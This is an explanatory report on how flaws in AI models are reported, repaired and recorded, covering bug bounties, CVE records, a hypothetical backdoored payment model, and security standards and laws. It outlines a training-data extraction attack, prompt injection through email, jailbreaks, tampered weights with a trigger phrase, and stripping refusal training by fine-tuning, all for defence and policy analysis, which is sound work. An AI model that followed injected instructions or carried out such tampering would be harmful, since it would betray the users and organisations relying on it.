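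FLARE-AI consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws. It has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending reports to more recipients also adds risk, because any of them could leak an unrepaired flaw. The Spectre embargo broke early even though relatively few companies knew about the flaw. FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not storing reports centrally, but it cannot control what recipients do with them.

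### What counts as a fix?

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print passages from its training data. OpenAI could block such requests, but the researchers pointed out that this would stop only one attack, because the model would still have memorised the passages.

The same distinction applies to most fixes for AI products. A developer can filter inputs or outputs, train the model further, or change the surrounding system.

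| Repair | What it changes | Main weakness | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks known attacks or forbidden answers | New wording may get through | Try many variations |
| Further training | Makes the behaviour less likely | May miss variations or harm other abilities | Repeat many attempts and variations |
| System change | Limits the data or tools that the model can use | Makes the product less useful | Check whether the access has gone |

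Changing the system is usually the most dependable repair for prompt injection, because the company then does not have to show that the model recognises every hostile sentence. Limiting what a model reveals can also help, and according to Cattell and colleagues this was the remedy for the copied Proofpoint spam classifier.

A jailbreak is harder to repair this way because the harm is in the answer itself. Developers can have a filter ready quickly, but further training takes longer. CERT/CC acknowledges that it is not always clear what "fixing" an AI vulnerability might mean.

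Finders have trouble checking any of these repairs on a hosted model. If an attack stops working, the developer may have repaired the flaw or blocked only the finder's account, an unrelated update may have changed the model, or the finder may have been unlucky. An attack that still works 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 300 times in a row, so a finder would need roughly 300 failed attempts in a row to be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. The result would apply only to that wording of the attack and that version of the model.

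Cattell and colleagues suggest keeping the examples from each accepted report and retesting them periodically, because an old flaw can return in a later version of the model. Developers would also add the examples to their training and test data. This could make a fix look more effective than it is, since a model may learn to refuse those exact examples and still answer similar ones. Keeping some variations of the examples out of the training data would make the test more convincing. Outsiders would also need the developer to say which version it tested, because many users of hosted models cannot see which version they are using.

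### Copies of open weights

The developer of a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only publish a new version and ask them to switch. Some will have renamed their copy, trained it on their own data or built it into a product. CERT/CC warns that a product may depend on a specific version of another developer's model, and that the product's maker may have no good way to inspect a model included as an opaque file.

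A developer's filters usually run on its own servers, so they do not protect downloaded copies. People who run their own copy can also remove much of its refusal training with a little further training, so releasing a better-trained version does not stop people from misusing the old one. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a file or put a warning on its page, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

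Open weights make flaws and fixes easier to check. A researcher can test the same file for months without anyone changing it, and can compare the old and new versions directly. But a fixed deadline has less effect when many users will never install the repair. Publishing a jailbreak for an open model helps people misuse it for as long as copies exist. Publishing a prompt injection flaw also helps attackers, but it gives companies that use the model a reason to restrict its tools. FLARE-AI's developers have left the problem of flaws that spread through adapted models for future work.

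### What developers pay for and what they publish

Developers are most willing to pay for reports of AI flaws that cause familiar security problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* counted how many policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. Ten accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, while three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Nine accepted model extraction, which threatens the company's own property, and one excluded it. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

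OpenAI has separate programmes for security and safety. Its security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. OpenAI has since raised the rewards. The maximum base payment is $100,000 for exceptional critical findings, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

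OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, announced on 26 March 2026, covers hijacked agents that leak data or take harmful actions, as well as problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a report must describe something OpenAI can address with clear steps, because the company wants to reward bug fixes, not requests for general improvements. The program excludes general jailbreaks, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (one that works across many questions) to get GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's test questions about biological and chemical risks.

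Other companies set similar limits but give different reasons. Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. Meta excludes problems that researchers cannot reproduce consistently. Anthropic encourages reports about model safety and has run what *FLARE-AI* describes as an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws, and its bounty excluded prompt injections unless they reached other users' privileged information, according to Cattell and colleagues.

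Google's first reason is weak when a jailbreak gets a model to give dangerous help, because the likely victims are people outside the session. The second is stronger, since a company could spend a lot on variations of an attack it already knows about. Universal jailbreaks are a sensible exception because they are rarer and each one shows that a developer's defences fail across a whole subject.

Developers also differ on what the public should learn. OpenAI argues that keeping a security flaw secret until it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation" can help protect users. It aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, but its policy sets no date for publication. A data leak caused by prompt injection could therefore stay secret indefinitely if OpenAI never considered its defences good enough.

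According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted to its main bounty programme from 1 December 2026 if they earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after a flaw is fixed and let finders remain anonymous. Google's reason is that researchers, and the AI agents they use, learn from good reports. The rule does not cover unfixed flaws or reports that earn less, so most jailbreaks will probably stay out of public view.

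Outside researchers can still set their own deadlines. The security company HiddenLayer normally publishes after 60 days and may allow 30 more, according to its *Responsible disclosure policy*. Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days before they described the repeated-word attack. If nobody can fully repair a flaw, waiting longer to publish may not make users much safer. Finders can publish which products are affected, how often the attack works and how customers can limit the damage, while withholding the exact wording of the attack.

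## What would a record of a model flaw need, and who should keep it?

React2Shell's record was useful because it named packages and versions that other people's tools could check for. An invented but realistic case shows how well the same kind of record would work for a flaw in a model.

### A backdoored payment model

Suppose a developer publishes Ledger-7B, a model that approves or rejects payment requests. An intruder steals an employee's password for the hosting site and replaces the model's weights with a version that approves any request containing a certain phrase. The developer notices three weeks later and restores the original. By then a software company has trained the altered weights further on hospital invoices and published the result as Ledger-Clinic, and other people have published dozens of adaptations.

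A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) could give a model flaw an identifier, as one did for a backdoor in ordinary software. In March 2024 an engineer found the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. The backdoor's CVE record, CVE-2024-3094, lists the two affected releases.

The table fills in a record for Ledger-7B. The CVE Program sets aside identifiers beginning with CVE-1900 for examples.

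| Field | Entry | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-1900-0001 | Yes |
| Product | Ledger-7B and its developer's name | For the original, but not for renamed copies |
| Affected versions | From the intruder's upload up to the developer's repair | Yes, if users know which version they downloaded |
| Derived models | No field | No |
| Fix | Download the restored weights | Only for unmodified copies |
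| Weakness type | CWE-506, embedded malicious code | Roughly |
| Description and public reference | A short account and the developer's advisory | Yes |
| Proof | Optional, with no standard form | Poorly |
| System configuration | Optional free text | Poorly |

### Product names and versions

The version field works fairly well for models. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face keep a history of each model, in which every saved change has its own identifier, called a commit hash. CVE records can use these as version numbers, so the CNA can mark exactly three weeks of Ledger-7B's versions as affected.

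Identifying a model by name is harder. A bank may keep the model in a folder called "finance-model-final", and a scanner can match a CPE name only if somebody has created one for that product. A package URL is more practical. It gives a package's type, publisher, name and version in a line of text. For the altered model, it might be `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/ledger-7b@4c1e`, with the full commit hash in place of `4c1e`.

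The package URL format is mature. Ecma International's *ECMA-427* (2025) made it a formal standard, and in October 2025 the CVE Program added a field for package URLs to its records. Participants had discussed the use of package URLs and CPE names only a week earlier, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025).

The rules for naming models were less developed, at least in 2024. A contributor on GitHub pointed out that one Hugging Face model can come in several file formats and that its package URL does not distinguish them. If the intruder had replaced the file in only one format, people using the others would get a false alarm. Package-URL's *PURL TYPES* lets publishers on Conan, which distributes C and C++ software, add labels such as the operating system. A similar label for a model's file format could prevent these false alarms.

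A package URL also identifies where somebody published a file, so anyone who uploads the altered weights under a new name gives them a new package URL. A cryptographic hash avoids this problem because every exact copy of a file has the same one. It is a short fingerprint of the file's contents, like those MD5 produces but made with a stronger algorithm. Hashes are older and better tested than package URLs, but CVE records have no field for them, and the October 2025 format does not let CNAs add their own fields to a product entry. A CNA could put the hash in the description, where a person might find it but a scanner probably would not.

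### Which derived models are affected?

Changing a single weight changes the whole hash, so whether a hash can find a derived model depends on how somebody made it:

- An adapter is a small separate file of changes that users load together with the original weights. The altered weights are still there, so their hash still matches.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. The backdoor may survive, weaken or disappear.
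- A quantised copy has rounded weights so that the model fits on a smaller computer. It usually behaves much like the original, but the hash is different.
- A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, and its behaviour is hard to predict.

CNAs can mark a product as "affected", "unaffected" or "unknown", and "unknown" may be permanent if nobody investigates. A CNA could list Ledger-Clinic as "unknown", but it would first have to find Ledger-Clinic and the dozens of other adaptations, because it cannot record that everything made from a certain file is suspect.

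A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product, could supply the missing link. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has had fields for AI models since version 1.5 in 2023, including details of their training data and test results, and it can list a component's ancestors. SPDX 3.0 added fields for models and datasets in 2024.

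Suppose Ledger-Clinic's maker publishes such a list and names the altered version of Ledger-7B as an ancestor. A hospital loads the list into its scanner, which checks each ancestor against the CVE records. The hospital gets an alert even if nobody there has heard of Ledger-7B. For React2Shell, NIST's staff had to make this kind of connection by hand when they added Next.js to the record.

The formats are ready, but much of the information is missing because publishers choose whether to fill in the fields, and usually nobody checks them. On Hugging Face, for example, uploaders don't have to name the model they started from. If somebody adapts Ledger-Clinic without naming it as the source, the next user's scanner won't find any flaws inherited from it.

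Even a complete list would show only where Ledger-Clinic came from, so its maker has to test whether the backdoor survived. If the maker sends ten requests containing the phrase and the model rejects all ten, the backdoor could still work up to about 26 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Sixty rejections in a row would lower that limit to about 5 per cent. The maker could publish its conclusion as a VEX statement, which tells customers whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. But VEX was designed for ordinary software, where an engineer can often show that the vulnerable code is absent, and sixty tests can't show that a model is "not affected".

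### The fix and the weakness type

A bank with an unmodified copy of Ledger-7B can download the restored weights. Ledger-Clinic's maker has to pay to repeat its training from clean weights, and some of the people who published adaptations have probably moved on to other projects. The record can also include a workaround, such as having a person approve payments above a certain amount.

The CNA also has to avoid creating a separate record for every adaptation. It could treat Ledger-7B like a software library. If a company that is a CNA learns of a flaw in another supplier's component, the CVE Program requires it to notify the supplier and, if the supplier is also a CNA, give it the first chance to assign the identifier. All the affected products can then refer to one record. This approach suits adapters best, because they leave the original weights intact, and fits merged models poorly.

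A CNA may temporarily omit the weakness type if it cannot yet determine it. The CWE has no entry for backdoored weights, but it has older ones for deliberate tampering. The XZ Utils backdoor is labeled CWE-506, for embedded malicious code. CWE-510 describes a "trapdoor", hidden code that responds to a special input and lets someone bypass the normal security checks. That description fits Ledger-7B closely, except for the word "code". Since CWE's maintainers accept that a weakness can come from data, either label would be defensible, but neither would help a researcher count AI flaws.

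### Proof and test conditions

The developer can easily prove that somebody tampered with Ledger-7B by showing that the published file's hash differs from that of its own copy, and anyone can repeat the comparison. But showing what the altered model does requires statistics.

Suppose a researcher sends the model 200 requests that it should reject. It approves 3 of them (1.5 per cent) without the trigger phrase and 188 (94 per cent) with it. Allowing for chance, the true rates are probably between 0.5 and 4 per cent without the phrase and between 90 and 97 per cent with it. Readers need the test without the phrase to tell a backdoor from a model that approves too many requests in general.

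Other people can check these figures only if they know the test conditions. A useful record would give the commit and file format, the prompt instructions, the temperature, the number of attempts and how the researcher judged success. CVE records have an optional place for measurements other than CVSS scores, so a CNA could include all of this now. But CNAs have no agreed names or units for these details, so software could not compare two records. This remedy is the least mature, and it would matter even more for a jailbreak, where there is no altered file to identify.

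The harm also depends on the system around the model. If a clerk checks every approval, the backdoor may do little harm, but if the software pays automatically, one request is enough to release a payment. A bill of materials lists the system's parts but usually leaves out whether anyone checks the model's approvals. For now, the CNA can describe the dangerous configuration in a sentence such as "exploitable where the model's answer releases a payment without a second check". This helps a careful reader, but a scanner cannot act on it.

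Whether to publish the trigger phrase is a harder decision, because Ledger-Clinic's maker can't run its sixty tests without the phrase, but criminals could use it against every copy that hasn't been replaced. The public reference has to support the record, which it can do without the phrase. The developer could then share the phrase privately with people who ask, if they know whom to contact.

### Keeping the record in the CVE list

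The CVE list is the best place to keep the Ledger-7B record, because scanners and government catalogues already depend on it. CVE records can hold most of the required information, and package URLs have made models easier to name. The records would be much more useful with file hashes, a link from a derived model to its parent, a standard format for test results, and a tag for AI flaws.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, argues that the CVE Program's traditional focus leaves out backdoored models and poisoned datasets. The company is partly right but overstates the gap, since CVE rules already allow records for tampered products such as XZ Utils. It also proposes no specific fields for a record.

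Adding new fields to the record would take a long time even if everyone agreed on them. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, participants ranked the record format among the areas most in need of work, but some wanted it kept stable because they had few people to handle changes. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already cause false alarms for ordinary software, and recommended putting package URLs in bills of materials. The forum reached no clear consensus on broader changes. AI developers will therefore probably get improvements that ordinary software also needs, such as package URLs, well before they get a field for success rates.

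New fields also wouldn't bring most jailbreaks into the CVE list. Models that were malicious from the start may belong in a separate list, like the public list of malicious software packages that the Open Source Security Foundation keeps. The entries in that list have their own identifiers and a format that some vulnerability scanners can read.

### Lists made for AI

Several public lists already cover AI, but they describe different things. Only the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) was designed to record individual flaws.

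| List | What one entry describes | Size | Main users | What it could hold on Ledger-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | A flaw in a model or AI system | 40 vulnerabilities | Researchers | The flaw itself |
| AI Incident Database | An event in which AI caused or nearly caused harm | More than 1,000 incidents | Researchers, journalists, policymakers | A fraudulent payment, if one happened |
| MITRE ATLAS | A method that attackers use against AI | More than 60 methods and 30 case studies by late 2025 | Security testers and defenders | The method, and perhaps a case study |
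| OWASP lists | A broad type of risk | Ten for language models, ten for agents | Developers, security teams, makers of testing tools | Nothing specific, only the type of risk |

AVID is the closest match. According to Keller, it is building a classification of AI failures at different stages of development, and it can accept flaws in a model's performance or ethics that are unrelated to security. But it has had no vulnerability entries since 2023, so defenders have little reason to check it. Few do, which gives researchers little reason to submit flaws.

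The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports. It can show which harms occur, but an entry about a stolen payment might not name the model, let alone the commit. If the developer found the backdoor before anyone used it, the database would have no entry for it.

MITRE ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used list of methods used in conventional cyberattacks. It covers methods for poisoning training data and tampering with models, and its case studies include Mithril Security's altered GPT-J-6B and the copied Proofpoint classifier. A security team can use it to plan tests or check for gaps in its defences. But like CAPEC, it does not list vulnerable products, so a bank could not use it to find out whether its own copy of a model was safe.

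OWASP's lists are the most useful for training developers. According to SC Media, whose article OWASP helped to produce, the 2026 list for language models again puts prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The other seven are supply-chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. "Hidden context" covers instructions users are not supposed to see, and OWASP advises developers to assume somebody will discover them. "Embeddings" are lists of numbers that represent a document's meaning. Many assistants use them to search a company's files.

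The separate list for agents, published in December 2025, covers risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and agents that act outside their instructions. Neither list could replace a record of an individual flaw. Ledger-7B, for example, would fit both "supply chain" and "data and model poisoning" on the list for language models, and OWASP warns that these risks increasingly overlap.

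The main argument for separate lists is that their owners can accept flaws that CNAs refuse and design their own fields. The lists can also change quickly because fewer tools depend on them. The main objection is that they could bring back the confusion over names that CVE was meant to end. Keller makes this point about AI, writing that attacks are harder to detect and repair deadlines harder to set when every researcher describes a poisoning method differently.

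Cross-references can reduce this problem. OWASP has linked its 2026 list to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS, and CVE records have an optional field for references to other classifications. The Ledger-7B record could therefore link to the ATLAS method for tampering with a model. Adding the link takes the CNA very little work and lets researchers group similar cases without a new CWE entry. AVID or something like it would then be most useful for jailbreaks and other flaws that have no CVE record.

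### An information-sharing centre

A private exchange could help with the trigger phrase. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies warn each other about attacks without telling the public. Banks have had one since 1999. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI-ISAC to share threat information across critical infrastructure, and encouraged companies to use existing channels to share known AI vulnerabilities.

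If such a centre existed, Ledger-7B's developer could send it the phrase, the test requests and a list of known adaptations on the first day. Banks and hospitals could then test their systems before the CNA published anything. The centre could also pass on early suspicions too weak to justify a CVE record.

But a centre's membership is limited, and would probably exclude most small companies and the person who adapted Ledger-7B at home over a weekend. Any member that received the phrase could leak it. Since the warnings are private, outside researchers could not count, check or learn from the flaws. A centre would therefore be a poor place to keep the only record.

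Palo Alto Networks supports the AI-ISAC. It argues that building on systems companies already use is the fastest way to get new AI standards accepted, and CVE's history supports this. But the company sells protection for AI models, so it benefits from a wider official definition of AI threats, because customers will want products that cover them. Its proposal also doesn't specify who would run the centre's records, what they would contain or which flaws would move from the centre to the CVE list.

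The government's centre was still only a plan in early 2026. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" in February and knew of no completion date. The centre does not appear to have launched since. Another organisation, which seems to be separate from the government's plan, already uses the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) says it monitors threats from the seabed to space.

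Companies could already report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems voluntarily to CISA and its partners, using a playbook the agency published in January 2025 (CISA, 2025). The playbook explains what CISA does with a report and how the information is protected, but it does not create a public list.

Gold Eagle, the newest US clearinghouse, is instead intended to handle flaws that AI finds in software, so Ledger-7B would be an odd case for it. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes it as a voluntary programme, announced on 14 July, that uses advanced AI to find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Its reporting tool followed in August. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), the tool removes duplicates and passes suitable reports to VINCE, CISA's platform for coordinated disclosure.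 *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, although the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first.

Legal risk may discourage companies from sharing information through any of these channels. If a developer admits to publishing a backdoored model, customers who lost money could sue. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that an older government council protected its members from liability for what they discussed, but its replacement does not. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it.

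According to Cybersecurity Dive, Andersen defended replacing the old council by saying that its charter had never explicitly covered cybersecurity and that the new council would let CISA set up working groups on particular topics. AI models would be a natural topic for one, but Ledger-7B's developer would still have to consult its lawyers before sharing anything with the group.

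## How do risk frameworks, formal standards and laws handle AI flaws?

Even a complete record of the Ledger-7B backdoor would help only the organisations that checked for it. Many organisations check for flaws because a risk framework, a customer's contract or a law requires it. These documents list outcomes to reach or controls to apply. They rarely mention individual flaws and rely on the CVE list, and the scanners built on it, to identify them.

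SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, for example, includes RA-5 on scanning for vulnerabilities and SI-2 on correcting flaws and installing updates. NIST's notes on RA-5 suggest tools that use CVE names. A company with the React2Shell vulnerability on its servers could meet both controls with ordinary tools. The scanner reported a CVE number, the developers installed the repaired version, and an auditor could compare the dates.

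Suppose a company's email assistant follows instructions hidden in incoming messages, and nobody has given the flaw an identifier. The scanner reports nothing, and no update is overdue because the maker has issued none. An auditor could find both controls in order while the assistant leaks the company's mail. Such controls work only if somebody has named the flaw, a tool or tester can detect it, and somebody can fix it.

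Some controls in the same catalogue don't need any of this. AC-6, for example, limits each program to the access it needs. An assistant that can't send messages outside the company is safer against prompt injection, including attacks nobody has found yet.

### Prompt injection in ETSI's standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and computing, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) in December 2025. The standard has 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models, and it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, as one of the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software.

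The email assistant's maker and the company that runs it must both analyse the threats to it. ETSI's examples for this step are data poisoning, model inversion (working out training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data), but not prompt injection. The examples are not a complete list, and ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack covers any specially crafted input, so a careful team would include prompt injection. But a team that considered only the examples would analyse threats involving the assistant's training data and miss attacks that arrive by email.

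The design requirements are more useful. The company must give the assistant only the permissions it needs and assess the risk of each one. This would limit the damage from a hostile email even if nobody had listed prompt injection as a threat.

Both organisations must then test the assistant. ETSI doesn't specify how many attempts to make or what attack success rate is acceptable, and leaves the method of checking compliance to a companion specification. The maker could send ten hostile emails, see the assistant ignore them all and record a pass, even though an attack that works one time in ten would fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time.

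If an outsider still finds the flaw, they will know where to report it, because both organisations must have a public disclosure policy. If the maker can't remove the threat, it must tell the companies that run the assistant, and they must tell their users. But ETSI does not ask anyone to request an identifier or label the weakness, and its references include MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's AI guidance but not CVE or CWE. Another company whose assistant uses the same model may therefore never hear of the prompt injection report.

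The maker must provide security patches "where possible" and have a contingency plan for cases where it can't. This is realistic, but it sets no deadline that an auditor could check. The company must also log what the assistant does, but analysing the logs is only recommended, and ETSI's examples of what might cause unexpected behaviour are data drift and data poisoning. Even if the company did analyse the logs, a successful attack might show up only as the assistant reading one email and sending another, which is part of its normal work.

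ETSI handles tampered models better. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so Ledger-7B's customers could have checked their files against the developer's originals, as long as the intruder couldn't change the hashes. Developers must also record where they got public training data, since they may learn only after training that somebody poisoned it.

### NIST's framework and drafts

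NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI risk, from unfair decisions to physical accidents. It has four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates and documents its system's security and resilience. NIST lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common concerns. A supplement for generative AI, published in July 2024, adds direct and indirect prompt injection and recommends testing for them.

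The framework also encourages organisations to share information, but it has no common format for recording what they find. Two companies could follow it, discover the same flaw in the same model and describe it so differently that nobody noticed the match. NIST's security specialists have started two projects that could bring AI closer to the rules security teams already use.

The first is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. Seven of its nine authors work for MITRE, which also runs the CVE and CWE lists. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) follows the outcomes of the general Cybersecurity Framework, so a company that already uses that framework would not have to learn a new structure. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft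 of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft has three focus areas. Only "Secure" is mainly about protecting AI systems, such as those that balance loads on a power grid. The other two cover how defenders and attackers use AI.

One outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework is that an organisation identifies, validates and records the vulnerabilities in its assets. Each step is difficult for a model whose behaviour varies and whose flaws mostly have no identifiers. The profile could help by stating what counts as validation, such as a minimum number of attempts. NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller public draft for later in the year, but that draft does not seem to have appeared by mid-November.

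The second project is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, each of which adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by choosing the relevant controls and adding instructions for applying them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. So far NIST has published a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, in January 2026. NIST (2026) plans to put the outline's content into two later reports. NIST still lacks the resources to map the catalogue to its guidance for AI developers, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025).

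The overlays are the most promising of NIST's projects for flaws without a CVE number, because they can change what a control requires. An overlay for assistants could define "scanning" under RA-5 as repeated tests with hostile prompts after every model update, and could count reduced permissions as a correction under SI-2. But NIST has started with predictive AI, where prompt injection is rarely a concern. The overlays also protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they would probably leave out most jailbreaks, as the CVE rules do.

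### What the formal standards cover

ISO/IEC 42001, one of the two most relevant standards from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, describes a management system for AI. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it has policies, assigns responsibilities and assesses risks, but the certificate does not mean that its models resist attack.

ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks on AI systems. ISO and IEC published it on 14 October 2026 (*Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, 2026). It describes at least a dozen attacks, with about a page on how each one works, what it can do, and how to detect and limit it, according to the consultancy IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026). An annex shows which attacks threaten which assets at each stage of a system's life.

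CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are preparing standards for the EU's AI Act at the European Commission's request. Their draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers cybersecurity.

| Standard | Stage in mid-November 2026 | AI attacks it names | Link to CVE or CWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published December 2023 | Poisoning, model theft and model inversion, as examples | None |
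| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | Poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft, prompt injection, output injection | Arranged by attack, not by weakness |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | Poisoning, model inversion, membership inference; indirect prompt injection in the introduction only | None; cites ATLAS and OWASP |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; public enquiry ended July 2026 | Data and model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection | No document is a required reference |

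The newer documents give prompt injection more attention, but none requires a CVE record or a CWE label for compliance. They are organised around what attackers do, which helps a team plan its defences but not learn that a particular product has a flaw.

The European draft is the most systematic. For data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", it has separate parts on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. It covers threats to generative AI in a single undivided clause of about a page. The draft also lets providers replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. This is sensible while defences are immature, though two providers with the same flaw could have very different protection.

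IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks that worry a system's owner and largely ignoring accidents and the harm users do to others with AI. For example, jailbreaking a chatbot to write scams is mostly outside the standard's scope. It is also outside the CVE rules, so developers get no guidance from either on how to handle it.

### How a standard is made

An international standard starts as a proposal to a committee. National standards bodies send experts to a working group, which writes drafts until the committee reaches consensus. Consensus means that nobody with an important interest keeps up serious opposition, even if some still disagree. Each participating country then has one vote on the draft, and its experts can send comments. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more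 than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee makes technical changes after that, the countries vote again on a final draft.

The committee for ISO/IEC 27090 began work in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. EchoLeak became public while countries were still commenting on the draft. ISO/IEC closed the vote on that draft on 10 July 2025, registered the final draft eight months later, on 12 March 2026, and published the standard seven months after that. The process took about four years, compared with 20 months for the CWE's prompt injection entry.

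*AI security standard 27090*, a post on IsecT's site, attributes ISO's slowness to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. That effort also makes a standard valuable, since a company in Brazil and its customer in Japan can both rely on a text that their countries helped to write. The delay is a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects, because advice on defending a language model may not be useful after four years, while guidance on storing documents safely still will be.

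ETSI took much less time. It published a technical specification (ETSI, 2025) in April 2025, national bodies voted on the European version between September and December, and the standard came out in December. ETSI could move quickly because, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the text builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA. Part of the standard still refers to "the voluntary Code". Reusing a text saves time, but its gaps carry over unless someone fixes them.

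CEN and CENELEC have shortened their process for approving AI Act standards. They began work on the Act's cybersecurity standard on 2 October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN. Countries commented on the draft during an enquiry from mid-May to mid-July 2026. A formal vote normally follows, and CEN-CENELEC lists one among the steps for this draft. But its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI Act standards to skip that vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee then leaves the comments for the next version, so the standard may be published without an attack that a country has pointed out is missing.

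Even the shorter route is slow. The enquiry on a related quality management standard opened on 30 October 2025, and CEN-CENELEC forecast publication for the end of January 2027, 15 months later.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. "Where appropriate", providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft European standard takes its main headings from this list.

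Once the Commission has accepted a standard as supporting a law, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the matching part of that law. Other providers have to prove compliance in their own way. ETSI's standard currently has no such effect, and its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue lists no EU law that it supports.

Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but an injected prompt is arguably an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and the draft standard includes prompt injection. A provider of a high-risk system would therefore be unwise to ignore it. Article 15 does not apply to an ordinary email assistant, which is not high-risk. The duties on high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply in November 2026.

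The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. This rule does not require them to report a flaw that has not yet caused serious harm.

### Reporting exploited flaws in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to computer programs. Since 11 September 2026, as scheduled, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the reporting platform that day. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* mentions an upgrade on 4 November.

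A manufacturer has 24 hours from learning that a vulnerability has been exploited to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), the final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. For an AI product, a filter that blocks one version of an attack would probably count as a mitigating measure. If the manufacturer has no corrective or mitigating measure, the 14 days don't start.

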